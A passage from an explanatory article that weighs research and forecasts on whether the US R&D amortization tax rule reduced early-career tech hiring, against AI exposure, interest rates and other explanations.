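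Companies with ample money largely kept up their research but bought back fewer shares and, by some measures, cut capital spending. If hyperscalers responded the same way, the rule would have slowed their chip purchases before it reduced their hiring of engineers, which is the opposite of budget competition. The study can't confirm this because it pools hyperscalers with hundreds of other companies. It also excludes companies whose fiscal years end between January and August, including Microsoft and Oracle.

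The average result is less certain than the pattern across companies. When Cowx and colleagues included only the December companies that had reported an effect of the rule in their accounts, the estimated fall was the same size but no longer statistically significant. Spending also began to fall in early 2022, when many executives still expected Congress to repeal the rule, so something else may have contributed. But the comparison companies knew the rule would soon apply to them too, and if they had already become more cautious, the study understates the full effect.

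### How many jobs the rule cost

At least half of research spending usually goes on the pay of scientists and engineers, though spending is not a direct measure of employment. *Bad breaks*, a later summary of the research by Cowx and her co-authors, says that companies also cut the number of people working on research, but gives no figure.

A 4.5 per cent cut could greatly affect new graduates for a short time. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and replaces the 100 who leave each year. If it reduces its staff by 45 only by hiring fewer people, it recruits 55 that year. The next year it needs to hire about 95 to keep its staff steady. A lasting shortage of junior jobs would require further cuts every year, or a preference, unrelated to the rule, for experienced people.

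The available job numbers are forecasts from before the rule took effect. EY (2019), an accounting firm working for an industry coalition, predicted that the rule would keep the number of research jobs 23,400 lower throughout its first five years, and annual pay $3.3 billion lower. *R&D Amortization Rule in 2017 Tax Law Will Cut U.S. Growth* (2021), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted a loss of more than 48,000 jobs after ten years, but the rule lasted only three. EY's forecast covers research jobs in every industry, yet it is less than half the number of job cuts that technology companies announced in the first quarter of 2026.

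### Where tax fails as an explanation

Quartz wrote that the 2017 law "arguably helped accomplish the opposite" of bringing jobs back to America. The rule may well have contributed to layoffs at some software companies, but it does not seem to explain the wider pattern of hiring.

The rule treated each dollar of senior and junior pay the same, so it gave companies no direct reason to replace beginners with experienced engineers. It also did not apply to most marketing work. If it had been the main cause of weak hiring at large technology companies, they should have cut engineers more than marketers, but SignalFire found that they cut marketers more.

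Young people did worst in industries that paid less of the extra tax. In *Key Industries Most Affected by Elimination of Full Expensing of R&D Activity* (2023), ITIF projected that the rule would cost manufacturers $31.7 billion in 2023, compared with $3.7 billion for the information sector. But in the payroll records studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell only slightly behind in manufacturing and much further behind in professional services, information and finance. This is a rough test, since few office workers at manufacturers do research, and a small number of engineers could lose their jobs without changing the total.

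The shortfall among young workers also persists when the researchers leave out technology companies, and it includes receptionists and customer service staff, whose pay the rule did not normally affect. A US tax rule cannot easily explain why early-career workers' share of new hires fell in Britain, Canada and Australia as well.

### Did hiring recover after July 2025?

If the rule had been holding back junior hiring, the 2025 law should have helped considerably. The company in the first table could recover $441,000, enough to employ almost three beginners for a year at $150,000 each. LeadDev's *What the end of Section 174 means for software developer hiring* (2025) suggested that the change could improve developers' job prospects. The law also increased the tax advantage of hiring developers in the United States, because companies still had to deduct the cost of work done abroad on the slow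 schedule.

Vacancies for software engineers have risen since about mid-2025, which fits that prediction, but young workers have not benefited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' shortfall in AI-exposed jobs kept widening up to June 2026. Graduate hiring at large technology companies also kept falling.

Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the tax reversal. AI agents improved greatly, chip spending rose sharply, and the government introduced the H-1B visa fee. The law that reversed the tax rule also let companies deduct the full price of servers again, which left them more cash for chips or staff. Any of these changes could have hidden a benefit from the reversal or produced the rise in vacancies without it. Some small companies may also have waited a long time for their refunds, because they had until July 2026 to choose to correct their old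 returns.

The tax rule could have contributed to the early decline even though its repeal brought no recovery, because companies may not undo a cut when its original cause is gone. An employer that stopped recruiting beginners in 2023 to pay a tax bill might have found by 2025 that it could manage without them, perhaps with the help of AI. Orosz writes that the rule may have reduced the hiring of American software engineers between 2023 and 2025 but was probably not the main cause. He puts more weight on the end of near-zero interest rates.
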